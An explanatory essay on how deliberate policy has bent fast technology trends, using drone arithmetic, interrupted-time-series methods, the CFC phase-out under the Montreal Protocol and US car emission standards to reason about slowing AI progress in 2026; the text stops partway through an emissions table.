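# How deliberate policy has changed fast technology trends, and what this implies for AI

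## What does it mean to bend a technology trend?

Many technologies grow or improve by a roughly constant percentage a year, sometimes for decades. Microprocessors, for example, became about a thousand times faster over twenty years. Governments have often tried to change these trends through laws, treaties, taxes and export controls, and firms have sometimes agreed on limits among themselves. The trend changed sharply soon after some of these attempts, while others had no visible effect.

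A policy bends a technology trend when it causes a measured quantity to depart lastingly from the path it would have followed without the policy. Applying this definition requires specifying the quantity and estimating a path that nobody observes, and it is easy to make mistakes in both steps.

### Growth, and how long a policy delays it

A quantity that grows by a constant percentage each period grows exponentially, so it adds more each period as it gets larger. At a growth rate of *r* per year, its doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + *r*) years, which is about ten years at 7% growth and about two years at 41%.

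If a city has 100 delivery drones and the number doubles every two years, it will have 200 in year 2, 400 in year 4 and 3,200 in year 10. On an ordinary chart, the curve looks nearly flat and then rises steeply, so growth seems to speed up suddenly even though its rate never changed. A logarithmic chart gives equal height to equal ratios, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 1,600 to 3,200. Exponential growth becomes a straight line whose slope shows the growth rate, and a change in that rate appears as a bend.

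Suppose the city's air traffic system can handle at most 3,200 drones, and the council passes a rule in year 4. The table compares growth without a rule to three possible results of the rule.

| Year | No rule | Level shift | Slope change | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 400 | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| 6 | 800 | 400 | 566 | 200 |
| 8 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 | 100 |
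| 10 | 3,200 | 1,600 | 1,131 | 50 |
| 12 | 6,400 | 3,200 | 1,600 | 25 |
| 16 | 25,600 | 12,800 | 3,200 | 6 |

In a level shift, the quantity drops or rises once and then resumes its old growth rate. Here, the council grounds half the drones. The line on the logarithmic chart drops, then continues parallel to its old course, and the city reaches 3,200 drones in year 12, two years later than it otherwise would have. Halving the quantity delays reaching a threshold by exactly one doubling time, however far off the threshold is. Grounding 90% of the drones would delay it by only 6.6 years.

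A slope change permanently alters the growth rate. If the rule stretches the doubling time from two years to four, the city reaches 3,200 drones in year 16, six years late. The delay is longer for higher thresholds. The city would reach 102,400 drones in year 36 instead of year 20, whereas the level shift would still delay it by only two years.

In a reversal the quantity shrinks, and the city doesn't reach the threshold while the reversal lasts. If the council repeals its rule in year 8, with 100 drones left, and the old growth resumes, the city reaches 3,200 in year 18, eight years late. The temporary reversal has then become a large level shift. The shift could be smaller, because operators might have stored their grounded drones or ordered better ones, and could then jump most of the way back to the old path. Writers on AI call this stored-up potential an overhang, and AI Impacts' *Are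 There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* identifies pauses imposed from outside as the cases where one might expect it.

Real histories can mix the shapes: world production of CFCs, the refrigerant and spray-can gases that damage the ozone layer, went through all three.

### Five things a policy can change

The council could target something other than total use (the number of drones in service), such as the harm each drone does. Suppose it requires quieter rotors, and noise per drone falls by half in year 4. Total noise is the number of drones times the noise of each, so it also falls by half. Then the fleet doubles, and by year 6 the city is as loud as before. As long as use keeps growing, a permanent improvement in each machine produces only a level shift in total harm.

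The council could also restrict access by licensing operators, which would change who flies drones but perhaps not how many fly. It could charge a landing fee, which would raise the cost of flying. Or it could try to affect the capability frontier, the best performance anyone can achieve with the technology at a given time. For drones, that might be the heaviest load any drone can carry.

Success on one of these measures is not evidence of success on another, and sometimes makes it harder to achieve. A cap on the number of drones limits total use, but it also gives operators a reason to want bigger drones, which may push the frontier outward. A landing fee may do the same if it is equal for light and heavy drones. Licensing can keep drones away from criminals while licensed firms improve them as fast as before. A city that bans drones cuts its own use to zero but does not slow research abroad.

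The frontier is also harder to reverse than the rest, because engineers still know how to build drones after a city grounds them. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper, includes this irreversibility in its model of a policy aimed at the rate of advance itself. In the model, society learns about a technology both by advancing it, which is risky because nobody can undo the advance, and by waiting, which has a downside because people are impatient. The paper's solution is a cap on the pace of advance that adapts over time, and this result holds across different assumptions about how the firm developing the technology learns and what it wants.

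A policy that changes an important input to research may change the pace of progress by a smaller proportion. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of restraint in AI, assumes that quadrupling the computing power devoted to research only doubles the pace of capability progress. Under that assumption, a treaty that cut research computing by three quarters would halve the pace, so inspectors who judged the treaty by the cut in computing would overstate its effect.

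### How to tell whether the policy did it

Nobody can visit the city as it would have been without its rule. Evaluators estimate that path, the counterfactual, and take the policy's effect to be the gap between it and what happened. The simplest estimate extends the old trend past the date of the rule. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain how to do this with a regression. Adapted to a growing quantity *Y*, with time *T* counted from the date of the rule, it reads

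$$\log_2 Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 X + \beta_3 T X$$

where *X* is 0 before the rule and 1 after it. The old growth rate is β₁, the level shift is β₂ and the slope change is β₃. For the drones, β₁ is half a doubling per year. Grounding half the fleet makes β₂ equal to −1, stretching the doubling time to four years makes β₃ equal to −0.25, and the reversal in the table makes β₃ equal to −1.

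Lopez Bernal and colleagues use Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005, as their worked example. In 59 months of hospital data, admissions for acute coronary events were about 11% below the earlier trend after the ban began, and adjusting for the seasons barely changed the estimate. But hospitals had been phasing in a new blood test for heart damage since 2000, and a change in diagnosis can alter the number of recorded cases even without a ban. The researchers also want analysts to decide in advance what shape of change they expect and how soon, because analysts who are free to choose any shape will find one that fits random noise.

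A comparison group helps separate a rule's effect from events that affect every city at once. If drone numbers also flatten in a neighbouring city without the rule, the council should not attribute the change to its rule. The evidence for an effect is stronger still if several cities adopt the rule in different years and growth slows in each city at the time of adoption, or if growth returns when a city withdraws the rule. Leakage complicates the comparison. If operators move to the neighbouring city, its count rises and the gap between the two cities exaggerates the rule's effect.

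Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) combined all of these elements in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*. They searched the carbon dioxide emissions of 41 countries, sector by sector, for sudden falls relative to a control group, without using any policy dates. They then compared the falls with a database of about 1,500 climate policies. They found 69 large falls, averaging 19%, and matched 63 of them to a policy that a government had adopted or tightened within a two-year interval around the fall.

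The matching dates are weaker evidence than they look. If 1,500 policies were spread evenly over 41 countries, four sectors and 25 years, each sector in each country would have more than one every three years, so a window of a few years would often contain one by chance. The comparison with other countries is stronger evidence. The remaining policies did not necessarily fail, because the method can detect only falls in emissions of at least 4.5 to 13%. Most of the matched breaks had two or more policies nearby, which makes their effects hard to separate. Earlier research attributed most of the fall in emissions from British power stations to a minimum carbon price introduced in 2013, but Britain had also tightened air pollution standards, subsidised renewables and announced the end of coal power.

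There may be no comparison group for the capability frontier, because the best performance anyone can achieve is a single figure for the whole world. Evaluators then have to estimate what would have happened without the rule by extending the old trend.

### Curves that flatten by themselves

Extending the old trend assumes that growth would have continued, and often it would not have. Markets fill up, or the technology approaches a physical limit. The standard description of such growth is the logistic curve, or S-curve:

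$$N(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

Here *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the initial growth rate and *t*₀ is the time when the quantity reaches half the ceiling. Far below the ceiling, the curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. Its growth rate then falls steadily, reaching *r*/2 at *t*₀.

In another version of the city example, customers never need more than 1,600 drones. The fleet starts at 100 and at first nearly doubles every two years, then grows more slowly as it nears that limit. In year 4 the council passes a rule that has no effect. The city has 557, 826 and 1,089 drones in years 6, 8 and 10, close to the 566, 800 and 1,131 in the table above, where a rule halved the growth rate. An evaluator who compared the fleet with an extension of the early trend would wrongly credit the ineffective rule with the slowdown.

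This is the main pitfall in judging technology policy. Politics makes it worse because legislators tend to act once a technology has become large and conspicuous, when it may also be nearing the limit of its growth.

Processor clock speeds nearly stopped rising after 2004, and no law was responsible. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* compares a desktop chip of 2014, running at up to 4.4 gigahertz, with one of 2004 that was only marginally slower. Forecasts had once put chips in the range of 30 gigahertz by 2010. Heat prevented this, because leaking current kept transistors' power use from falling in step with their size. If a government had capped clock speeds in 2004, the cap would now look like a great success. Over the same decade, the number of transistors on the chip rose about elevenfold, so an evaluator who tracked only clock speed would also have missed most of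 the progress.

The dispute over China's one-child policy of 1979 is about births, but it raises the same problem of estimating what would have happened without the policy. The popular claim that the policy averted 400 million births usually assumes that birth rates would have stayed at earlier, higher levels, although fertility had already fallen steeply during the 1970s. In *Assessing the impact of the “one-child policy” in China*, Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019) instead built a "synthetic China", a weighted average of 63 other countries that matched China's fertility, income, schooling and other characteristics before the policy, and followed it forward for comparison. They concluded that a milder programme of 1973, which promoted later marriage and fewer children, had mattered a great deal, and that the one-child policy had added little.

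Goodkind (2019), in *Formal comment on “Assessing the impact of the ‘one-child policy’ in China”*, replied that the choice of which characteristics to match was subjective and led to an underestimate of the policy's effect. The objection is fair, since a synthetic control is only as good as the characteristics it matches. But it does not justify the figure of 400 million, which assumes that China's birth rates would never have fallen on their own.

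The opposite mistake is to see a ceiling that is not there. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that AI models' "time horizon" had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the same data and put its inflection point, after which growth slows, at 6 June 2025. The S-curve fitted better than METR's exponential, but the paper measured error in raw horizon lengths, so a few recent and very large values dominated the measure. Ge, Bastani and Bastani wrote that the data alone could not rule out either curve.

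Later evidence went against the S-curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a critique of METR's chart, describes an exponential increase up to the last model plotted, Claude Mythos, in May 2026. In November, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If governments had adopted a limit on AI in February and judged it against the S-curve, the limit would have seemed to speed up progress, even if progress would have been faster without it.

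Ge and colleagues also offer a reason why long exponential trends are so hard to interpret. They model overall capability as the product of several component technologies, each following its own S-curve and levelling off later than the one before. They prove that this product grows exponentially at first, slows as successive components level off, and stops growing once the last one has. Adding a new component can restart growth. In this model, the counterfactual for a technology depends partly on inventions that nobody has made yet, which a regression on past data cannot include.

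### Why people ask this about AI in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, people inside the AI industry were calling for slower progress. More than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He was hoping to delay the crossing of a threshold, so the same arithmetic applies as for the drones. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, a one-time setback would have to cut it to less than a third to delay the crossing by one year, and to about an eleventh to delay it by two. Halving the growth rate would delay the crossing by a year only if, at the old rate, the threshold were still at least a year away when the limit began.

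## How was the growth of CFCs reversed?

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Chemists at General Motors developed them in the 1920s to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. CFCs were neither, and they were cheap, so manufacturers later used them to propel the contents of spray cans, fill the bubbles in insulating foam and clean microchips.

Hardly anything in the lower atmosphere breaks a CFC molecule down. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. Two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed in 1974 what would become of them, as Maxwell and Briscoe recount in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), a history of the industry's part in the affair. The gases drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits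 off their chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom then destroys ozone in a cycle:

$$\mathrm{Cl + O_3 \rightarrow ClO + O_2}$$

$$\mathrm{ClO + O \rightarrow Cl + O_2}$$

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom to react again, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and harms crops.

CFCs stay in the air for decades, so the damage in any year depends on emissions over a long period. Chlorine would have kept building up even if production had been held constant. In 1986 officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that only an immediate cut of 85% would stop the buildup.

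### Fifty years of production

AFEAS, an industry research programme, compiled the longest record, *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production*, from manufacturers' confidential reports. Output of the two main gases, CFC-11 and CFC-12, rose from about 41,000 tonnes in 1950 to 812,000 tonnes in 1974, growing 13% a year and doubling every 5.6 years. It then fell by 26% in eight years, to 599,000 tonnes in 1982. Output grew again at about 6% a year, and by 1987 it was within 1% of its 1974 level. From 1989 it fell steeply, reaching 34,000 tonnes in 2000.

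Two tables of manufacturers' sales that the UN's climate convention holds, UNFCCC's *CFC-11 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002) and UNFCCC's *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002), divide these totals by use. Added together, in thousands of tonnes, they give:

| Year | Spray cans | Refrigeration and air conditioning | Closed-cell (insulating) foam | Other uses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
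| 1976 | 432 | 155 | 59 | 105 | 751 |
| 1982 | 208 | 180 | 118 | 93 | 599 |
| 1987 | 225 | 247 | 220 | 115 | 807 |
| 1990 | 49 | 182 | 167 | 66 | 464 |
| 1993 | 19 | 206 | 114 | 22 | 362 |
| 1996 | 8 | 48 | 5 | 10 | 71 |
| 2000 | 2 | 19 | 7 | 7 | 34 |

The fall in CFC sales between 1976 and 1982 came entirely from spray cans. Sales for that use dropped by more than half, while sales for refrigeration and insulating foam kept growing.

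Governments deserve only part of the credit for the decline in CFCs. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other firms followed. Total CFC output fell that year, but some of the drop was temporary, since output rose 8% the next year. Spray-can sales fell 19% in 1977, before the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, although firms could see the ban coming. Canada and several European countries introduced similar bans at around the same time.

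The change was cheap because people could switch to pump sprays or roll-on deodorants. Neither needed much research, as Dugoua points out in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (2021), an economic study of the ozone treaties. The bans did not cover other uses of CFCs. Sales for those uses grew by 5.6% a year from 1976 to 1987, so total sales rose again once spray-can sales stopped falling.

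For the two gases together, the move away from spray cans delayed growth beyond the 1974 level by about thirteen years, much like grounding half the drones in the earlier example. Growth after 1982 was also slower than the previous rate of 13%, but governments had hardly restricted CFCs in foam and refrigerators, so maturing markets are a more likely reason than policy.

The series leaves out producers in the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China, and several in India and Argentina. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982) included estimates for most of them. Adding these estimates reduces the fall in output between 1974 and 1981 from 21% to 11%. The estimates are rough because Soviet figures existed only for 1968 to 1975, and the association assumed that their growth of 18% a year had continued. It put Eastern Europe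 at 15% of the Soviet figure and China at zero. The two-gas total also leaves out CFC-113, whose output more than doubled between 1982 and 1989.

Producers may have had a further reason to expand in the mid-1980s. A treaty that orders cuts from a past level of production rewards countries that raise production before the treaty fixes that level. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, looked for this behaviour with a model in which American and foreign producers each choose their output in response to the other's, using national income as a proxy for demand and the oil price as a proxy for costs. An extra tonne of American output led to 1.06 extra tonnes elsewhere before 1975 and 1.78 from 1983 to 1987. Between the same two periods, the American response to an extra tonne of foreign output fell from 0.84 to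 0.58 tonnes.

Auffhammer and colleagues attribute about 200,000 tonnes of extra production to these changes. This would be a small part of the 3.6 million tonnes that the reporting firms made from 1983 to 1987. The evidence for a strategic motive is also indirect, because the model used only 30 annual observations and sales for foam and refrigeration were growing strongly anyway.

### What the Montreal Protocol required

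In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which obliged them to take "appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer but set no limits. The same year, British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Governments agreed on binding limits in Montreal in September 1987.

The Montreal Protocol froze each rich country's production and consumption of CFCs at the 1986 level, then required a cut of 50% by 1998. It also froze halons, a group of fire-extinguishing gases that damage ozone. The protocol defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country could not comply by closing its factories and importing the gases instead.

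Governments then tightened the limits twice before the 50% deadline. In London in 1990, they agreed that rich countries would end production of the most damaging substances by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the CFC deadline forward to 1996 (US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?*).

These changes were essential. NOAA's projections show that the 1987 terms, even with the London amendment, would only have slowed the growth of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere. The projected amounts fall in the long run only with the Copenhagen terms.

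The treaty made such revisions routine by requiring governments to reconsider the limits at least every four years, with advice from expert panels on the science, environmental effects and available technology. Governments could therefore start with a cut that industry thought feasible and deepen it as the evidence and substitutes improved.

Several other provisions dealt with countries that might otherwise have stayed out:

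- Members restricted trade in CFCs, and in products containing them, with countries that had not joined. They also threatened to ban imports of products whose manufacture used CFCs, even if the finished product contained none. A country that stayed outside to keep making CFCs would therefore have lost customers.
- Developing countries had longer to comply. Under the London terms they had until 2010, ten years more than rich countries.
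- Rich countries paid for part of the transition through a Multilateral Fund and shared technology.

By 2009, every country in the United Nations had ratified the protocol. Members still report their production and trade, and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has compiled the 2024 and 2025 data for a committee that deals with non-compliance.

The treaty also steered manufacturers towards particular replacements. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) contain hydrogen, so most of what is released breaks down before it reaches the stratosphere. Per tonne emitted, they destroy 88 to 98% less ozone than CFC-11. They allowed refrigeration and foam-making to continue with less harm, and governments later agreed to phase them out too. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone. AFEAS recorded 189 tonnes of HFC-134a in 1990 and 132,000 tonnes in 2000.

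But most HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. The treaty had shifted some of the harm from the ozone layer to the climate, and in 2016 its members agreed in Kigali to limit HFCs as well.

### How large was the fall?

In NOAA's scenario without a treaty, emissions of all ozone-depleting substances grow by 3% a year after 1987. By the mid-2050s, ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere reach nearly ten times their 1980 level, and harmful ultraviolet light at ground level roughly doubles.

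If production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 had also grown by 3% a year, it would have reached about 1.2 million tonnes in 2000. Actual output by the companies in the AFEAS series was 97% lower. At the 6% growth of the mid-1980s, production would have reached 1.7 million tonnes, and the gap would have been 98%. With no growth, the gap would still have been 96%, so the choice of growth rate hardly affects the estimate here.

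The measured fall in CFC production depends on which producers are counted. The AFEAS series shows a 94% fall between 1987 and 1997, but it leaves out many producers in developing countries, which had more time to comply with the Montreal Protocol. Dugoua calculated from UN data that world production and consumption fell by more than 80% within a decade.

Emissions fell more slowly than production, because old refrigerators and foams kept leaking the gas inside them. NOAA estimates that emissions of all ozone-depleting substances fell by almost 80% between 1987 and 2022. Levels of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere respond even more slowly. They peaked in 1998 and should return to their 1980 level around 2066.

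All these comparisons assume that no government or company would have cut CFCs without the treaty, which is unlikely. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein concluded that reducing CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if it acted alone. A 1987 EPA analysis found that the benefits, mostly from avoided cancers, far exceeded the costs to industry. The size of the fall therefore does not show how much of it the treaty caused.

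### Why DuPont changed its position

A common explanation for the treaty's success is that companies already had substitutes to sell. The American chemical company DuPont is the main test of this explanation because it made about a quarter of the world's CFCs.

DuPont had opposed limits for more than a decade. Its chemists identified several possible replacements in the 1970s, but they were either too toxic or too expensive. Manufacturers expected the replacements to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and customers had no reason to pay more while CFCs were legal. When the EPA proposed in 1980 to limit CFC uses other than spray cans, DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to lobby against the plan. The plan stalled, and around 1981 the company stopped funding its research on substitutes.

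The report of the ozone hole revived the threat of regulation. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began reviewing the evidence, using the latest production figures. They concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. One of them, Joe Steed, also believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. That September, DuPont called for an international limit on CFC emissions. It estimated that substitutes could reach the market in volume in about five years if companies had the necessary incentives.

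Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont also saw a commercial opportunity. The loss of the spray-can market had left American factories with too much capacity, and CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than ten years. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and fewer competitors had the skill to make them.

An international limit suited DuPont better than an American one. Because of the earlier American ban on CFC sprays, American producers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market, while European firms went on selling. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) argues more generally that companies' choices about technology shaped the ozone rules as well as being shaped by them.

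It is less clear how strict a limit DuPont wanted. According to Smith (1998), the company lobbied from 1986 to 1988 for a quick and binding agreement and then for deeper cuts. Maxwell and Briscoe report that it preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. In March 1988, six months after the signing in Montreal, DuPont's chairman still maintained that the science did not justify dramatic reductions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, the company announced a complete phase-out three weeks later, and the chairman attributed the decision to a new scientific report that linked CFCs to a 2.3% thinning of the ozone layer since 1969.

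Company officials told the Los Angeles Times that substitutes for the main uses, chiefly refrigeration, were still at least five years away (*Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*). DuPont had candidate molecules and a plan to profit from them, but no products ready to replace CFCs. The plan depended on regulation, because the substitutes were expensive and would have had little market while CFCs remained legal. DuPont's self-interest helps explain why the treaty was possible, but it does not show that the treaty was unnecessary.

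### Did the treaty cause the search for substitutes?

Dugoua tested this by counting the patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 molecules experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs. The search covered American patents and a large collection of journals, and used every known name of each molecule.

To allow for a general rise in research after 1987, Dugoua used a comparison group of 28 hazardous air pollutants, molecules with similar industrial uses but no connection to the ozone layer. Patents and articles on these had followed much the same trend as those on the substitutes before 1987. In a simplified form, the main regression is

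$$Y_{mt} = \beta D_m P_t + \lambda_m + \lambda_t + \gamma_t X_{mt} + \varepsilon_{mt}$$

*Y* is the number of patents that mention molecule *m* in year *t*. *D* is 1 for the CFC substitutes and 0 for the comparison molecules, and *P* is 1 after 1987. The λ terms control for lasting differences between molecules and for changes that affect all molecules in a given year. *X* describes the subjects of the documents that mention each molecule. The coefficient β measures how much more the number of patents rose after 1987 for the substitutes than for the comparison molecules.

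The effect was about 21 extra patents per substitute per year from 1988 to 1992, an increase of almost 400% over the pre-treaty average of 5.4. Articles increased by more than 500%. The effect became statistically significant in 1989 for patents and 1990 for articles.

These percentages are probably at the high end, because about 40% of the patents mentioned more than one substitute and the regression counted those patents once for each substitute. Dugoua also counted each document only once and compared the total with a weighted mix of other molecules. The increases were still large with this method, at about 135% for patents and 180% for articles.

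Patenting of CFC substitutes rose gradually after the treaty was signed in September 1987, and many of the firms involved had never patented one before. If companies had been hiding finished substitutes, they would have rushed to patent them once the treaty made them valuable, but monthly counts show no such burst. DuPont and its rival Allied did file a few patents within weeks of the signing that later inventors cited heavily, so they probably had a head start on some processes, but most of their patents came after 1989.

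By contrast, the number of patents on the 14 molecules barely changed after the bans of the 1970s, because companies could replace aerosol sprays with products that needed no new molecule, such as roll-on deodorants.

A harder problem is that the ozone hole became news at about the same time as the treaty. Scientists firmly attributed the hole to CFCs in March 1988. The comparison group cannot remove the effect of this news, because the news concerned CFCs and not the other pollutants. Dugoua responds that patents also rose sharply for most of the six substitutes with uses that consumers never see, such as industrial chillers. This makes consumer pressure an unlikely explanation, but firms may still have been preparing for national laws that the ozone hole would have prompted without the treaty. The estimate also covers everything that followed from 1987, including the later amendments and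 the national laws that put them into effect, so it cannot isolate the effect of signing the treaty.

### Would countries have cut CFCs anyway?

Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, made the best-known case that countries would have cut CFC emissions even without the Montreal Protocol. In their theory, each country cuts emissions only until cutting another tonne would cost it more than it would gain. Countries would then cut too little for the world as a whole, but they would still cut something, and the size of the cut would rise almost linearly with national income.

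Murdoch and Sandler found this pattern in the reductions of the late 1980s, before the treaty's cuts were due. Income and two measures of national preferences (political freedom and distance from the equator) explained most of the differences between countries. In an earlier version of their paper, they suggested that the treaty might be "more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation".

Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, showed that the institute that published the emission figures had filled in many of them without measurements. Its procedure appears to have created a false link between income and emission cuts. When Wagner repeated the analysis with figures that countries had reported to UNEP, the straight-line relationship disappeared.

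Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that their figures were those available to governments at the time, and so were the right ones for modelling what governments chose. The figures are a poor basis for measuring how much each government cut, though they may fairly describe what governments believed about one another. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the emissions that countries would have chosen separately with those they would have chosen together and concluded that the treaty did have an effect.

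Even if Murdoch and Sandler were right about the 1980s, their argument would apply only to the modest first cuts, not to the complete phase-out. Dugoua offers a way to reconcile their view with the later phase-out. The 1987 target may have been close to what countries would have accepted on their own, but it was binding, so companies invested in meeting it. Their research lowered the expected cost of further cuts, and governments could then agree in 1990 and 1992 to limits that had seemed too expensive in 1987.

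The sales figures fit this account. About half of the fall between 1987 and 1990 came from spray cans, where alternatives were cheap and much of the change might have happened without a treaty. Sales for refrigeration, however, were higher in 1993 than in 1990, then fell by 77% in the three years to 1996, the deadline for rich countries. Sales for insulating foam fell by 96% over the same three years. If customers had been switching because substitutes had become better or cheaper, so many would probably not have switched just before a legal deadline. The treaty and the national laws behind it therefore probably caused most of the later fall and a smaller share of the early one.

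### How scientists caught a violation

The ban on CFC-11 became worldwide in 2010. After that, the only large expected source was leakage from old foam and equipment, so the amount in the air should have declined steadily. Two independent networks of monitoring stations, one run by NOAA, measure the gas at remote sites around the world. After 2012 they recorded a slower decline than expected, which meant somebody was releasing more of it.

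In 2018 a team led by NOAA scientist Stephen Montzka announced that emissions had averaged about 25% higher in 2014 to 2016 than in 2002 to 2012, an increase of more than 13,000 tonnes a year. The likely cause was unreported production. Researchers then used measurements closer to the source to trace at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces (NOAA, 2021).

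The treaty's members called for immediate action, and China announced new inspections and stricter enforcement. Global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes (26%) between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, which was about the level before the violation. Air samples from Mauna Loa in Hawaii point to the same region. While emissions were high, air arriving from East Asia in autumn carried extra CFC-11 along with other industrial gases. By 2019 the other gases still arrived together, but without the extra CFC-11.

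The monitoring had limits. About five years passed between the start of the rise and its announcement, and scientists never fully located the rest of the increase. Air sampling also detects only the gas that escapes. Much of the new CFC-11 probably went into insulating foam, which will leak for decades. NOAA estimates that 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes had been added to such stores by 2020, or roughly 1 to 8% of all the CFC-11 that the AFEAS companies produced up to 2000.

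But the violation was a small part of the remaining problem. Ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine have declined more slowly than scientists projected in 2007. NOAA attributes most of the difference to emissions that the treaty permits, which leak from old equipment and foam or escape from factories that use the controlled gases as raw material for other chemicals.

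## How much did emission standards change cars?

Whereas the Montreal Protocol ended the production of CFCs, the United States addressed air pollution from cars by limiting the grams of pollutant that a new car could emit per mile, without limiting how far people could drive. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, 2023) found that emissions per mile from new vehicles have fallen by more than 99% since these limits began.

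The limits cover carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas that forms when fuel burns incompletely; hydrocarbons, which are mostly unburnt fuel; and nitrogen oxides, which form when the engine's heat combines nitrogen and oxygen from the air. In 1952 the chemist A. J. Haagen-Smit discovered that hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides from cars contribute to smog.

Carmakers had little commercial reason to reduce emissions, because a cleaner exhaust costs the buyer money and mostly benefits other people. In 1961 they voluntarily fitted cars sold in California with a device that reduced leaks from the crankcase, but they did not actively develop other controls. According to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, even the president of the Society of Automotive Engineers wrote in 1970 that consumers would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars and that regulation therefore had to shape the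 market.

### A limit that no car could meet

California set exhaust limits for 1966 models, and the federal government followed for 1968 models. Manufacturers met both sets of limits by adjusting their engines. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970 went much further, requiring 90% cuts in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 1975 and in nitrogen oxides by 1976.

This was a technology-forcing rule, which sets a standard that existing products cannot meet so that firms have to invent a way to meet it. Engineers had used catalysts to clean exhaust as early as 1959, but nobody had a converter ready for mass production. Lee Iacocca of Ford and other executives warned that the requirement "could prevent continued production of automobiles" (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007, *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*).

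The government delayed the targets. In 1973 it replaced the 1975 targets with interim limits. In 1977 Congress postponed the hydrocarbon target to 1980 and the carbon monoxide target to 1981, and it relaxed the nitrogen oxide target from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. New cars did not have to meet the original nitrogen oxide target until the mid-1990s, almost twenty years late. But even the interim limits roughly halved the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons that a new car could emit, and nearly every car needed a catalytic converter to comply.

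In a converter, exhaust flows over a surface coated with platinum, palladium or rhodium. These metals speed up reactions that turn the pollutants into harmless gases, and the reactions do not use up the metals. The converters of 1975 burned off carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. For carbon monoxide the reaction is

$$\mathrm{2CO + O_2 \rightarrow 2CO_2}$$

The "three-way" converters of 1981 also removed nitrogen oxides, through reactions such as

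$$\mathrm{2NO + 2CO \rightarrow N_2 + 2CO_2}$$

Burning carbon monoxide requires oxygen, but too much oxygen prevents the removal of nitrogen oxides. An oxygen sensor and electronic controls therefore keep the air-fuel mixture close to the point where both reactions work.

Lead ruins a catalytic converter by coating its catalyst. Refiners had added lead to petrol for decades to make engines run smoothly, so the converter was useless without a new fuel. The EPA made filling stations offer unleaded petrol from 1974, and cars with converters had to use it. The limit on exhaust therefore changed the oil industry's product too, and began the removal of lead, a toxic metal that the limit did not cover.

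The EPA later estimated that the equipment for the full 90% cut added about $746 to the cost of a car.

### Emissions per mile and in total

The table shows, in grams per mile, the federal limits for cars and what cars emitted before the limits and in 2020. The 2020 figures for hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides are approximate because they come from applying the percentage falls that Jacobsen and colleagues measured to the rates before controls.

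| Pollutant | Before controls | Target in the 1970 Act | 1975 limit | 1981 limit | 2007–16 limit | New cars in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
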